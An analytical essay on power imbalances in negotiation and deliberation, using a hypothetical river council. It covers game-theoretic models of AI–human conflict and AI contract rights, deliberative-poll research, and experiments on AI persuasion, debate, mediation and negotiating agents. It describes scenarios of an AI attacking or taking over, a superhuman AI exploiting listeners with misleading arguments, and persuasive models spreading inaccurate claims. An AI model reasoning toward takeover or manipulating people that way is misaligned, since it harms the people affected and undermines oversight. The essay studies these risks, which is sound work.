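Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other attacks, attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0, and if the other does not, it yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the choice that is best for each player separately leaves both worse off.

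Promising not to delete AI systems would not reliably help. Suppose that humans exploit the AI but guarantee it 1,500, keeping 3,500 for themselves. The AI prefers this to war, and humans prefer it to leaving the AI alone. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such guarantee would work. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI from attacking, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone. The guarantee is also hard to believe because any security it gives the AI is a direct loss for humans, as *Beyond Control*, a forum post on the proposal, explains.

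Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. No court could enforce a treaty against all-out war, since the winner would have destroyed the court. But courts could enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In their model, each deal gives each side a payoff of 3, and the deals can continue as long as neither side attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained more than 5,000, which is more than it would have gained from a successful surprise attack.

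### What the peace depends on

Salib and Goldstein concede that the incentives to cooperate would not hold for an arbitrarily powerful AI. Whether or not humans have given such a system rights, they write, "We are dead either way". But they argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before those incentives failed. Whether they are right depends on the cost of a conflict, the value of human work to the AI and how long both sides expect to keep dealing with each other.

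In their example, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. By the same reasoning, an AI that was certain to win would expect 80% from fighting, so it would still do better with a peaceful split that gave it more than 80% and left humans the rest. If it could win without destroying anything, humans would have nothing to offer for peace. So a party that is sure to lose is protected only by the damage the war would do.

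The weaker side can try to increase that damage. Retreating armies have burned their own crops, and Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would automatically destroy resources an AI wanted if the AI took over. The farmers in the valley might likewise plant mines at the reservoir site. Such a threat works only if the stronger party can't disarm it first, which is doubtful when that party is better at planning.

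The value of human work to an AI depends on which resource the AI finds scarcest. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and is better than humans at every task. If its scarcest resource is computer chips, it gains by hiring people to maintain its servers, because people do not need chips to live and the AI can save its own for finding primes. If its scarcest resource is energy, people use up what it needs. They write that it would then do best to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

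They suggest that a more powerful AI would be less likely to run short of energy, since it could help build fusion reactors. But an AI that is short of chips can build more factories, which take land, materials and power. Over a few decades, a shortage of chips may turn into a shortage of things that humans also need. The AI would then face the operator's choice about the valley and compare what people produce with what it could make from the resources that keep them alive.

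The third condition, repeated dealing, is less secure than the figure of 1,667 suggests. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more rounds. But if each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of payments of 3 adds up to only 3,000, less than the 5,000 gained by attacking. For the payments to exceed 5,000, the discount must be below 0.06% a round. A discount that small is plausible if a round is one of billions of contracts signed every year, but not if a round is a year of trade. The model also treats 5,000 as the attacker's entire gain. A winner that could run the captured power stations and factories by itself would keep earning income from them.

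Some evidence from human affairs suggests that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases each community could still seriously harm the other, so this evidence cannot show whether trade would restrain a party with nothing to fear.

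Even on Salib and Goldstein's own figures, peace is only one of two stable outcomes. A side that expects an attack still does better to attack, so each has to trust the other to keep trading. That trust is harder to sustain if both can foresee a date after which the AI will no longer need humans. Humans would want to attack shortly before that date, the AI would want to attack before they did, and the same reasoning would lead each side to attack earlier still. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end.

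Contract rights could bring that date closer, because an AI could spend its earnings on weapons, influence or better versions of itself. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, including a ban on AI systems improving their own capabilities without human oversight and a requirement to disclose how they use their computing power. As they point out, fines could deter an AI that has property to lose, but this would work only while humans could still collect them.

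## How unequal speakers fare in deliberation

A party with nothing to offer and no way to threaten can still argue. The Melians tried to, but the Athenian envoys refused to discuss justice, the subject on which the Melians had most to say. In deliberation as its theorists intend it, nobody could use military force to exclude an argument. The advantages of money, education and fluency are harder to exclude, and they may help people win even when the other side has the better argument.

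### The force of the better argument

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the deliberative ideal its best-known form. In his ideal discussion, participants raise and answer every relevant argument, and only the "unforced force of the better argument" changes anyone's mind. Everyone with something relevant to contribute must be present and have an equal chance to speak. Participants must mean what they say, and no threat or pressure may affect which claims they accept.

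No real meeting satisfies these conditions, but they are useful for judging one. On the river council, they would rule out the operator's threat to neglect the fish ladder. The operator could keep its dam, as long as owning the dam did not help it win the argument.

The political scientists Jack Knight and James Johnson argued in 1997 that deliberation requires both an equal chance to speak and a roughly equal capacity to influence others, which depends on education, reasoning skills and command of the language being used. By this standard, two farmers and a part-time clerk would be at a disadvantage against forty hydrologists, even if the chair gave each side an hour. But the standard cannot require everyone to end up equally influential, since a good argument ought to persuade more people than a bad one.

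Habermas's ideal also seems to leave little room for self-interest. A farmer who says that her family cannot live on the water from a 25-unit schedule gives the council relevant information, but she also pleads her own case. In 2010 the political theorist Jane Mansbridge and several colleagues proposed allowing such claims, and even some kinds of negotiation, as long as nobody uses force or threatens sanctions and participants can regard the result as fair. Under this proposal, the towns could trade land for water, but the operator could not threaten to flood their fields.

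The operator's licence is still a problem, because it gives the towns a poor fallback even if nobody threatens them. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* accepts bargaining as long as people justify its use at some point in a deliberative process, with reasons that those seeking fair terms could not reasonably reject. By that standard, the operator would have to defend the licence itself before relying on it, and the fact that it already holds the licence would probably not be enough.

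### Who gets a hearing

In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders doubted that such reasons would get a fair hearing. She cited research on American juries, in which women, non-white jurors and poorer jurors spoke less than well-off white men and rarely became foreman. Other jurors were also more likely to interrupt and dismiss them.

Sanders argued that calls for calm, rational and unselfish discussion favour people who already talk that way. Education might help others learn to do the same, but it would not stop some listeners from ignoring certain people, however well they speak. She wrote that "one cannot counter a pernicious group dynamic with a good reason", in a passage quoted by Peter Levine, who teaches civic studies.

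Levine takes these objections seriously, partly because he and a colleague found that many activists from the Global South shared them. But he points out that privileged people may also feel no need to give reasons, and that ordinary people have long demanded reasons from rulers who would rather not give them. The towns' clerk may lose a debate with the company's lawyers, but would probably still prefer that to the company announcing its decision without one.

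Other critics thought that a fair meeting would come too late to prevent domination. Ian Shapiro, a political scientist at Yale, argued in 1999 that politics is about interests and power. Rich donors can shape the terms of public debate by financing politicians and campaigns, so they have less need to win an argument once deliberation begins.

The philosopher Iris Marion Young (2001), in *Activist challenges to deliberative democracy*, presented the dispute as an exchange between a deliberative democrat and an activist. The democrat wants opponents to talk until they find a policy acceptable to all. The activist replies that powerful officials have no motive to sit down with him and would steer the discussion if they did. He prefers tactics such as marches, boycotts and occupations. When the democrat suggests designing meetings so that inequality matters less, the activist becomes more suspicious,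 because a well-run meeting could make an unfair society look fair.

Young thought that democracy needs both activities, although people can seldom do both at once. Drake (2007), in *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation*, quotes her advice to "affirm them both while recognizing the tension between them". Talisse (2005), in *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, sided with the democrat and objected that people who assume they already know what justice requires have trouble deliberating. The politics of such an activist would be close to what Harman calls truth politics. But protesters need not be so certain. The towns might block the road to the dam only because the operator has refused to meet them.

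In *Deliberation Before The Revolution*, Fung (2005) asked how people who believe in deliberation should act when others rely on force. He considered whether public pressure could bring powerful parties back to the discussion, since refusing to give reasons may damage their reputation. Some deliberative theorists add that a speaker always has listeners besides the opponent. If the operator's delegate walks out, the towns can take their case to the operator's customers, the newspapers and the licensing office. This answer works as long as the operator needs something from one of these audiences, but a dominant party could ignore them all.

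### Evidence from deliberative polls

Evidence can partly settle whether the advantaged usually win over the others, and much of it comes from Deliberative Polling, a method developed by the American political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers invite a random sample of the public and pay them to attend. They send out balanced briefing papers, assign people at random to small groups with a moderator, and let them question experts. Participants complete an anonymous questionnaire before and after the event. They do not have to agree on anything, and moderators discourage votes and shows of hands.

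Fishkin and other researchers pooled 21 of these polls from Britain, the United States, the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria. The polls had 5,736 participants in 372 groups, whose discussions of different issues gave 2,601 cases. The researchers counted men, the better educated and the better off as advantaged. They placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each group's average moved towards its advantaged members' starting opinion.

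For example, suppose a group of twenty starts with an average score of 0.6, and its advantaged members start at 0.8. If three people lower their scores by 0.1 each, the average falls to 0.585. This counts as −0.015 because the group has moved away from its advantaged members.

This was also the average result for people advantaged in all three respects. The averages were 0.008 for men, −0.013 for the better educated and almost exactly zero for the better off. On every measure, fewer than half of the cases moved towards the advantaged. Participants' opinions changed by about 0.2 on average, so they were not simply clinging to their views.

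The researchers concluded that people had mostly weighed the merits, because a wish for approval or deference to confident speakers should have pulled most groups towards the advantaged. But if persuasive people are as common among the poor as among the rich, they could sway many groups without producing any pattern by income.

In *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)* (2016), Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues came closer to testing this by measuring how well people argued. EuroPolis brought 348 citizens from across the European Union to Brussels in May 2009, with interpreters in every group. The researchers coded 944 speeches about migration from 13 of the 25 groups and checked whether each participant ever met six standards, including giving a sophisticated justification, appealing to the common good and respecting other people's arguments.

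About 10% of participants met all six standards. Working-class participants from Central, Eastern and Southern Europe scored lowest, and those from Central and Eastern Europe gave no sophisticated justifications. Less skilled participants were somewhat more likely to report keeping thoughts to themselves for fear of how others would react. Sanders would have expected both the low working-class scores and the self-censorship.

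However, the initial opinions of the most skilled tenth had no detectable effect on what other participants thought afterwards, and the most skilled changed their own minds about as much as everyone else. Opinions changed more in groups whose members justified their claims better, but not in any particular direction. *Beyond Polarization (2026)* linked opinion change after deliberation to participants selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, but found that the link depended on how the researchers defined a good argument.

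That definition matters to the towns because Gerber and colleagues scored the form of an argument without judging its content, so a well-presented but false claim about irrigation could have scored highly. The results suggest that people respond to reasons, but the results cannot show that those reasons were sound. Gerber and colleagues also caution that the participants did not have to reach a decision, which makes it hard to apply the findings to public bodies that do.

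### When the group has to decide

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, studied groups that did have to decide. They put 470 people into 94 groups of five, with anywhere from zero to five women in each. Each group had to choose a fair rule for redistributing money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes. The rule could, for instance, let members keep everything they earned or make them share it all equally. Some groups decided by majority and others had to be unanimous. Members discussed the choice without a moderator, for 25 minutes on average, and then voted by secret ballot.

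If everyone had spoken equally, each person would have taken up 20% of the discussion. The actual shares in the mixed groups were as follows.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each man | Majority rule: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Unanimity: each woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
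| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

Under majority rule, a woman alone among four men spoke much less than they did. Under unanimity, the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers' explanation is that a group that needs every vote has a reason to include everyone.

Members tended to name the people who talked most as the most influential. The only woman in a majority-rule group was never voted most influential. When women were outnumbered, a woman was voted most influential in 25% of the groups that had to be unanimous and in 13% of those that decided by majority.

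Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, found that when a majority-rule group had few women, those women received more negative interruptions than positive ones. They then saw themselves as less influential, and so did others. This could also change the group's decision, since groups in which women had more authority were more generous to the poor.

These experiments used small groups of white Americans who did not know one another, with six to ten groups in each condition. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, women still spoke much less than men when they had a three-to-two majority under majority rule. EuroPolis found no difference in quality between men's and women's arguments. But the two studies measured different things, and EuroPolis participants had moderators and no decision to make, so it is hard to know which difference explains the contrasting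 results.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for the river council, because the operator is in a minority there. A man alone among four women did almost 29% of the talking when the group had to decide unanimously, far more than under majority rule. Unanimity made the group attend to whoever was in the minority, even someone who did not need the help.

### What the rules can do, and what they need

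A moderator can stop a company's lawyers from interrupting a clerk, call on people who have not spoken, and ask speakers to explain jargon. Karpowitz and colleagues note that moderators often focus more on airing different views than on giving disadvantaged people equal time, so they may need explicit instructions about speaking time. Moderators also need enough independence to interrupt a party that pays for the venue.

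Random selection makes it harder for a strong party to fill the room with its supporters, and it usually puts people of differing views and abilities in every group. It is never perfect, because people with little interest in a subject are especially likely to stay away. It also does not work for choosing the members of a body like the river council, because there is only one dam operator, but the towns could use it to choose advisers for their delegates. A random sample of residents could spend a weekend studying the operator's charts, question hydrologists from both sides and then record their opinions privately. They would not have to agree, and the delegates would learn what neighbours who had heard the evidence thought.

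Someone reliable would have to check the charts, though. Balanced briefing papers protect inexperienced participants only if somebody can judge what a balanced paper should include, and the operator may own the only long record of the river's flow. The towns might demand access to the data and money to hire their own hydrologist. If the two sides' experts disagreed about the charts, the council would need a way to settle the dispute or to decide despite it. An official who could rule on a briefing paper's accuracy would be a modest version of the outside authority that Latour wanted to avoid.

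Unanimity offers a different kind of protection because it lets a party reject a conclusion even when it cannot explain what is wrong with the argument. A clerk who suspects a chart is wrong but cannot find the mistake can still vote no. This veto is valuable when the existing arrangement is tolerable, but when that arrangement favours the stronger party, the veto mainly protects that party from change. If the towns, the biologists and the oyster growers all want a new licence, the operator can block it with one vote and carry on under the old one.

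It also undermines the explanation for why unanimity helped the outnumbered women, which was that the other members needed their votes. An operator content to let the talks fail does not need the towns' votes, so it has no reason to encourage a quiet farmer to speak.

In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could end a session of parliament by objecting, and in the eighteenth century neighbouring powers bribed deputies to do so. The veto was supposed to protect every member from the rest, but it also meant that an outsider who wanted Poland to stay weak had to bribe only one of them. Majority voting would have made this more expensive, but it allows a strong party to bribe a majority and ignore everyone else.

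### A much larger gap

The people in these studies differed in schooling, confidence and social standing, but all were ordinary human speakers, and the reassuring results may depend on this. Every EuroPolis group that Gerber and colleagues analysed included both strong and weak speakers. When skilled people disagree, each can expose the other's mistakes, and less skilled members benefit from listening. They lose this protection if all the skilled speakers are on the same side. The best speakers at EuroPolis were also willing to change their minds, which a party with fixed aims would not be.

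Suppose the towns' clerk notices nine out of ten misleading arguments. If the operator's delegate tries five of them and the clerk has the same chance of catching each, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With fifty attempts, it is more than 99%. A human delegate would lose all credibility well before the fiftieth, so ordinary debates are safer than this calculation suggests. But a superhuman AI might be able to predict which argument the clerk would miss, and would then need only that one.

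The evidence would also become harder to interpret. Marina Lindell, a Finnish political scientist, reports that people who know less about a subject seem to change their opinions more when they deliberate. They may be learning, or they may be easier to mislead. In the deliberative polls, researchers could at least treat movement towards the views of men or the rich as a possible sign of domination, because they had no reason to think that either group was usually right. But if one participant understood the river far better than the others, honest discussion should move the council towards that participant's view, and so would skilled manipulation.

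A large gap does not have to be harmful. A patient expert can teach the farmers to check the charts themselves, and one that wants them to understand might do this very well. But the farmers could not tell whether they had such an expert from how convincing they found it. They would need a test that did not depend on its explanations, such as watering one field with the recommended amount and weighing the crop. Tests like this work for irrigation because the harvest comes within months, but they are much less useful for a forty-year licence.

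### Winning over the spokesperson

In an assembly like Latour's, most of those affected, such as farmers and salmon, never hear the arguments because spokespersons attend for them. A strong party therefore only has to win over those few spokespersons, rather than persuade all the farmers or understand the salmon.

A stronger party can dominate deliberation by capture, which means getting a spokesperson to serve its interests instead of those of the people or things they represent. Bribery is the crudest method. A biologist who hopes for a research grant from the dam operator might report every result honestly but choose to study fish hatcheries, which the operator likes, instead of spring releases, which it doesn't. The towns' clerk might avoid a quarrel with the operator because her brother works at the dam. Moderators who divide speaking time fairly would not notice either problem.

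A loyal spokesperson can also lose the argument. The clerk may spend months with the operator's engineers and come home convinced that 25 units of water are enough. Her neighbours did not hear the discussions, so they cannot easily tell whether she has learned something, made a mistake or accepted a favour.

The towns could require the delegate to bring any agreement back for a vote. This would give them a second chance to spot a bad deal, though people who had missed the evidence might reject a good one. A bylaw that sets a minimum of 35 units would stop her from acting on any argument for a lower number, good or bad. If every delegate came with such instructions, the council could bargain but not deliberate.

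Secret voting has a similar drawback. It makes it harder for the operator to punish a delegate or check that a bribe has worked, but it also prevents the towns from finding out how their own delegates voted. The towns might use secret ballots for a random sample of residents, who speak only for themselves, and open ballots for delegates, who answer to others. Replacing delegates every few years would make capture more difficult, but the newcomers would face engineers who had spent their whole careers on the river.

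The salmon have fewer options because they cannot dismiss the biologists who represent them. The council could appoint two biologists from separate institutions and treat any disagreement between them as a reason to look more closely. This would help if the operator had influence over only one of them, but not if it could persuade both. Any harm to the salmon would become visible only when fewer of them returned from the sea, several years after the biologists had signed the agreement.

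## What experiments show when AI systems persuade, mediate and negotiate

The most skilled speakers at EuroPolis had no detectable effect on the other citizens' opinions, but nobody had asked them to persuade anyone. Researchers have since used AI systems to persuade people, to mediate, and to negotiate on someone else's behalf. In these experiments, unlike the human ones, one participant can be measurably more capable than the others.

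### Against champions and professionals

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders who had strong incentives to succeed. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

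| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. As coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly.

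For a council that votes, the number of opponents who change sides matters more. Among participants who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. If the operator had to win over two opposed delegates who responded like these participants, and independently of each other, an AI would win both about 23% of the time and the best human group about 12%. A unanimity rule would therefore stop most attempts, although the operator could try again the next year.

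The AI's lead seems to have come from the amount it wrote. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited an AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A moderator could easily impose the same limits on a council. These limits would do little against a party that needed only a few well-chosen arguments, but the models in this experiment needed more than that to outdo the coached debaters.

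In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

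The fading of persuasion is reassuring when people can revisit a decision, as voters can at the next election. It would not help the towns if their delegate signed a forty-year licence on the day of the conversation. The council could allow time for it by requiring a second vote some months after the first, as long as the operator could not keep talking to the delegates in between.

### More claims, fewer of them true

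In an earlier set of experiments on what makes a model persuasive, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British participants (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate persuasive effect remained after a month.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive, and a tenfold increase in training computing power was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text, could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. Giving a model personal information about its listener added less than half a point on average. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence worked much better, making it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

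However, models that made more claims also tended to get a larger share of them wrong. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since one model that was told to make things up became less accurate but no more persuasive.

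Participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims they had read, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with feeling they had learned a lot. Farmers looking at the operator's charts would have the same difficulty.

A persuasive model need not be expensive. In the 2025 experiments, researchers had a second model pick the most persuasive reply at each turn from a small model that anyone can download. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The towns could probably afford such a system and might use it to win over the operator's customers, but it would not help them check whether the operator's charts were correct.

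### When a second AI argues the other side

An AI adviser might help the towns more if it argued against the operator's AI in front of them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a similar arrangement, which AI safety researchers call debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to a question, and a person decided between them. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft policy, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

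The human judges answered correctly 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. In a comparison condition, the judge questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, which might be right or wrong. Accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. This supports the idea that less skilled listeners benefit when skilled speakers disagree, and suggests that questioning one speaker helps them much less than hearing another argue the opposing side.

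The improvement was modest, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Combining several human judges in a weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weaker AI judges were less dependable than people. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one version of the experiment, but most AI judges did not improve as much, and some became less accurate. So if the towns hired an AI to answer the operator's, they would do better to judge the exchange themselves than to leave it to a weaker model.

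The two debaters were also equally capable, because they were the same model. The towns would need an adviser as capable as the operator's and free of the operator's influence. If one party had an AI far better than any other, nobody could supply an equally capable opponent.

### Who instructs the mediator

An AI can also take part without taking a side. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues introduced the "Habermas Machine", named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who held that the better argument should prevail. It wrote statements for a group based on members' opinions and revised them in response to their criticisms. Participants often preferred its statements to those of human mediators, according to *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026).

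The members' preference is weak evidence of who benefits from the statement. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that in systems like this one, a language model both writes the candidate statements and predicts how each person would rate them. The designers must choose how to pick a winner from those predictions. Some other platforms favour statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree, which is also a choice about what it means to represent a group.

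Suppose an AI mediator drafts two statements for the river council and predicts how each member would rate them out of 10. The first calls for a new licence, and the towns, the biologists and the operator would rate it 9, 9 and 1. The second calls for more research into the licence, and they would rate it 6, 5 and 5. A mediator told to maximise the average rating would choose the first statement, which averages 6.3 against 5.3. A mediator told to maximise the lowest rating would choose the second, as would one told to find a statement everyone will sign. An instruction to seek agreement is therefore not neutral, because it gives the most weight to the member most willing to go without an agreement, in this case the operator.

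Revel and Pénigaud argue that a group should use AI-written summaries to learn about itself, and warn strongly against using them to make binding decisions. The river council might ask for several statements chosen by different rules and publish the rules. That would make it harder for the operator to influence the outcome by paying for the mediator's design, but members would still have to choose among the statements.

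*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes a neutral language model that mediates bargaining. Two parties tell the model their private priorities, and it proposes a replacement for their deal, which takes effect only if both accept it. With this information, the model can find trades that neither party would risk suggesting. For instance, the towns might care most about water in July and the operator about water in January, but each might hide this for fear that the other would demand more in return.

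Because both sides must accept any replacement, neither has to take one it thinks is worse than the original deal. But if the operator's fallback has already won it 80 units and left the towns with 20, any replacement both accept must be worth at least 80 to the operator. The mediator can increase the total, but it doesn't remove the difference in strength that shaped the original deal.

### Bargaining through unequal delegates

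Experiments where models bargain with each other give some idea of what a better negotiator does. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real cars, houses and electronic devices, with each model playing both buyer and seller. The buyer had a budget, and only the seller knew an estimated wholesale price.

The researchers compared deals in which one side had a weaker model with deals in which DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, represented both sides. Sellers with weaker models accepted prices 9.5% lower on average and 14% lower in the worst case. Buyers with weaker models paid up to about 2% more. A seller's profit can fall by a much larger percentage than the price. If a house costs its seller 80% of the usual price, selling it for 9.5% less removes almost half the profit.

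Some of the weaker models lost money through plain mistakes. The smallest of the nine, Qwen2.5-7B, went over its client's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Several models revealed their budget to the seller, and sometimes then agreed to pay more than the list price. A delegate for the towns would make the same mistake by telling the operator the least water the towns would accept.

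Unlike these buyers and sellers, the agents in *Project Deal* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, had human clients who might have complained. Anthropic interviewed 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, gave each a budget of $100, and let AI agents trade on their behalf for a week without further instructions. It ran the same market four times. In two of the runs, Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

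People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, with a median item price of $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on the prices it got, so a client with a weaker model could not make up for it by asking it to bargain harder.

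Clients barely noticed the difference between deals made by Opus and deals made by Haiku. They rated the deals' fairness at an average of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. When 28 people who had been represented by each model in turn ranked the results without knowing which was which, 17 preferred Opus's result and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split that uneven could easily happen by chance, but with so few people, the test could also have missed a real tendency to notice the difference.

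People exchanged their belongings only in the run where Opus represented everyone, so anyone represented by Haiku was rating an imaginary sale. Someone who had actually received $38 for a bicycle might have asked around. But a person who sees only one deal has nothing to compare it with, and the river towns will never see the schedule a better delegate would have negotiated.

A more capable model does not always get the better terms. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that, in supply-chain bargaining, which company made a model affected the division of gains about as much as differences in capability between models from the same company. Unsafe agreements were concentrated among the weaker models. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave some agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents understood it but did not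 reliably use it to get better terms, and the opening offers largely determined the agreements.

Earlier research reviewed in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* found that people can also exploit AI negotiators through persistence and deliberately misleading prompts, and that these systems tend to concede where a human would hold out. The AI systems in these experiments therefore had a clearer advantage over people in persuasion than in bargaining. This may be because their strength lies in producing information quickly, and negotiating also requires judging when to say no more.

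### Agents that speak for the public

Anthis and colleagues used AI delegates that interviewed people about AI policy and then argued on their behalf in a group, while another model drafted and revised the group's decision. At first, the delegates wrote general policy statements, and they agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. The researchers then asked them to divide a budget among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another.

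The researchers measured an agent's influence by comparing the budget its client wanted with the one the group adopted. They added up the differences, halved the total and subtracted the result from 100. In the river example, if the towns want 60 units of water in summer, none in spring and 40 in winter, but get 25, 10 and 65, the differences are 35, 10 and 25. These add up to 70, and half of that is 35, so the schedule scores 65 out of 100 for how well it matches the towns' wishes.

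In 5,947 discussions between AI agents representing simulated people, agents got closer to their clients' wishes when the clients told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later in each round also did better. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than each of the other four models, and Mistral Large had less. Whether an agent relied on logic or on personal stories and emotional appeals made no significant difference.

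A client can therefore gain influence without having a better case, by choosing a better model or telling it to give less ground. If every client did the same, they might cancel out each other's advantage but make the meeting longer and less cooperative. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how many turns each agent gets to speak. This might reduce the advantage of talking more, but clients who could afford better models would still have an advantage.

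The researchers then had 746 Americans each try three methods: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to one AI that decided alone. Their average satisfaction out of 10 was 7.6 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for letting one AI decide. They rated the first two methods about equally fair. One participant complained that their agent had been "steamrolled", and 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

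People changed their own preferred budgets slightly more when they took part themselves, by 15.4 points compared with 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. They might have learned more in the discussion, or the four AI agents might have influenced them more directly. This experiment cannot show how a group of people would fare against one stronger agent, because each discussion included at most one human.

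### Whether a strong model carries the group

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested which member a group ends up following when its members exchange no arguments. They put 24 AI agents in a group, with eight each running on a large, a medium and a small model. Each agent started with 20 copies of a meaningless label, such as "fmhja", in its memory, and agents running on the same model started with the same label. At every step, one randomly chosen agent said a label, and another added it to its memory and forgot the oldest entry. Eventually, the whole group used the same label.

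In all seven model families, groups settled most often on the strongest model's label. In a simpler version with two models and two labels, the stronger model won 67% to 83% of the time in the four families tested. When the researchers mixed three models of similar size from different families, no model clearly won.

They explained the result with an equation in which *x* is the share of the group's speech that uses a model's label, and *w* is that model's assertion strength, meaning how strongly it favours whichever label is most common in its memory. A label spreads when *w* × *x* is greater than the sum of *w* × *x*² over all the labels. For the Gemma 4 family, they estimated *w* at 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52 for the large, medium and small models. If each label starts with a third of the group's speech, *w* × *x* is 1.15, 1.06 and 0.84, and the sum is 1.02. The small model's label therefore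 starts to decline immediately, while the other two spread, the large model's fastest. Chance also affects the outcome, but the large model's label won 78% of the time.

The stronger model won because it was more consistent, though its label was no better than the others. Habermas's ideal doesn't account for this kind of influence, which works through neither reasons nor threats. A council makes some similar decisions, such as which year to use as the baseline for measuring the river. Two years may be equally reasonable, but once everyone uses the operator's choice, later arguments about whether the towns are getting their fair share will start from it.

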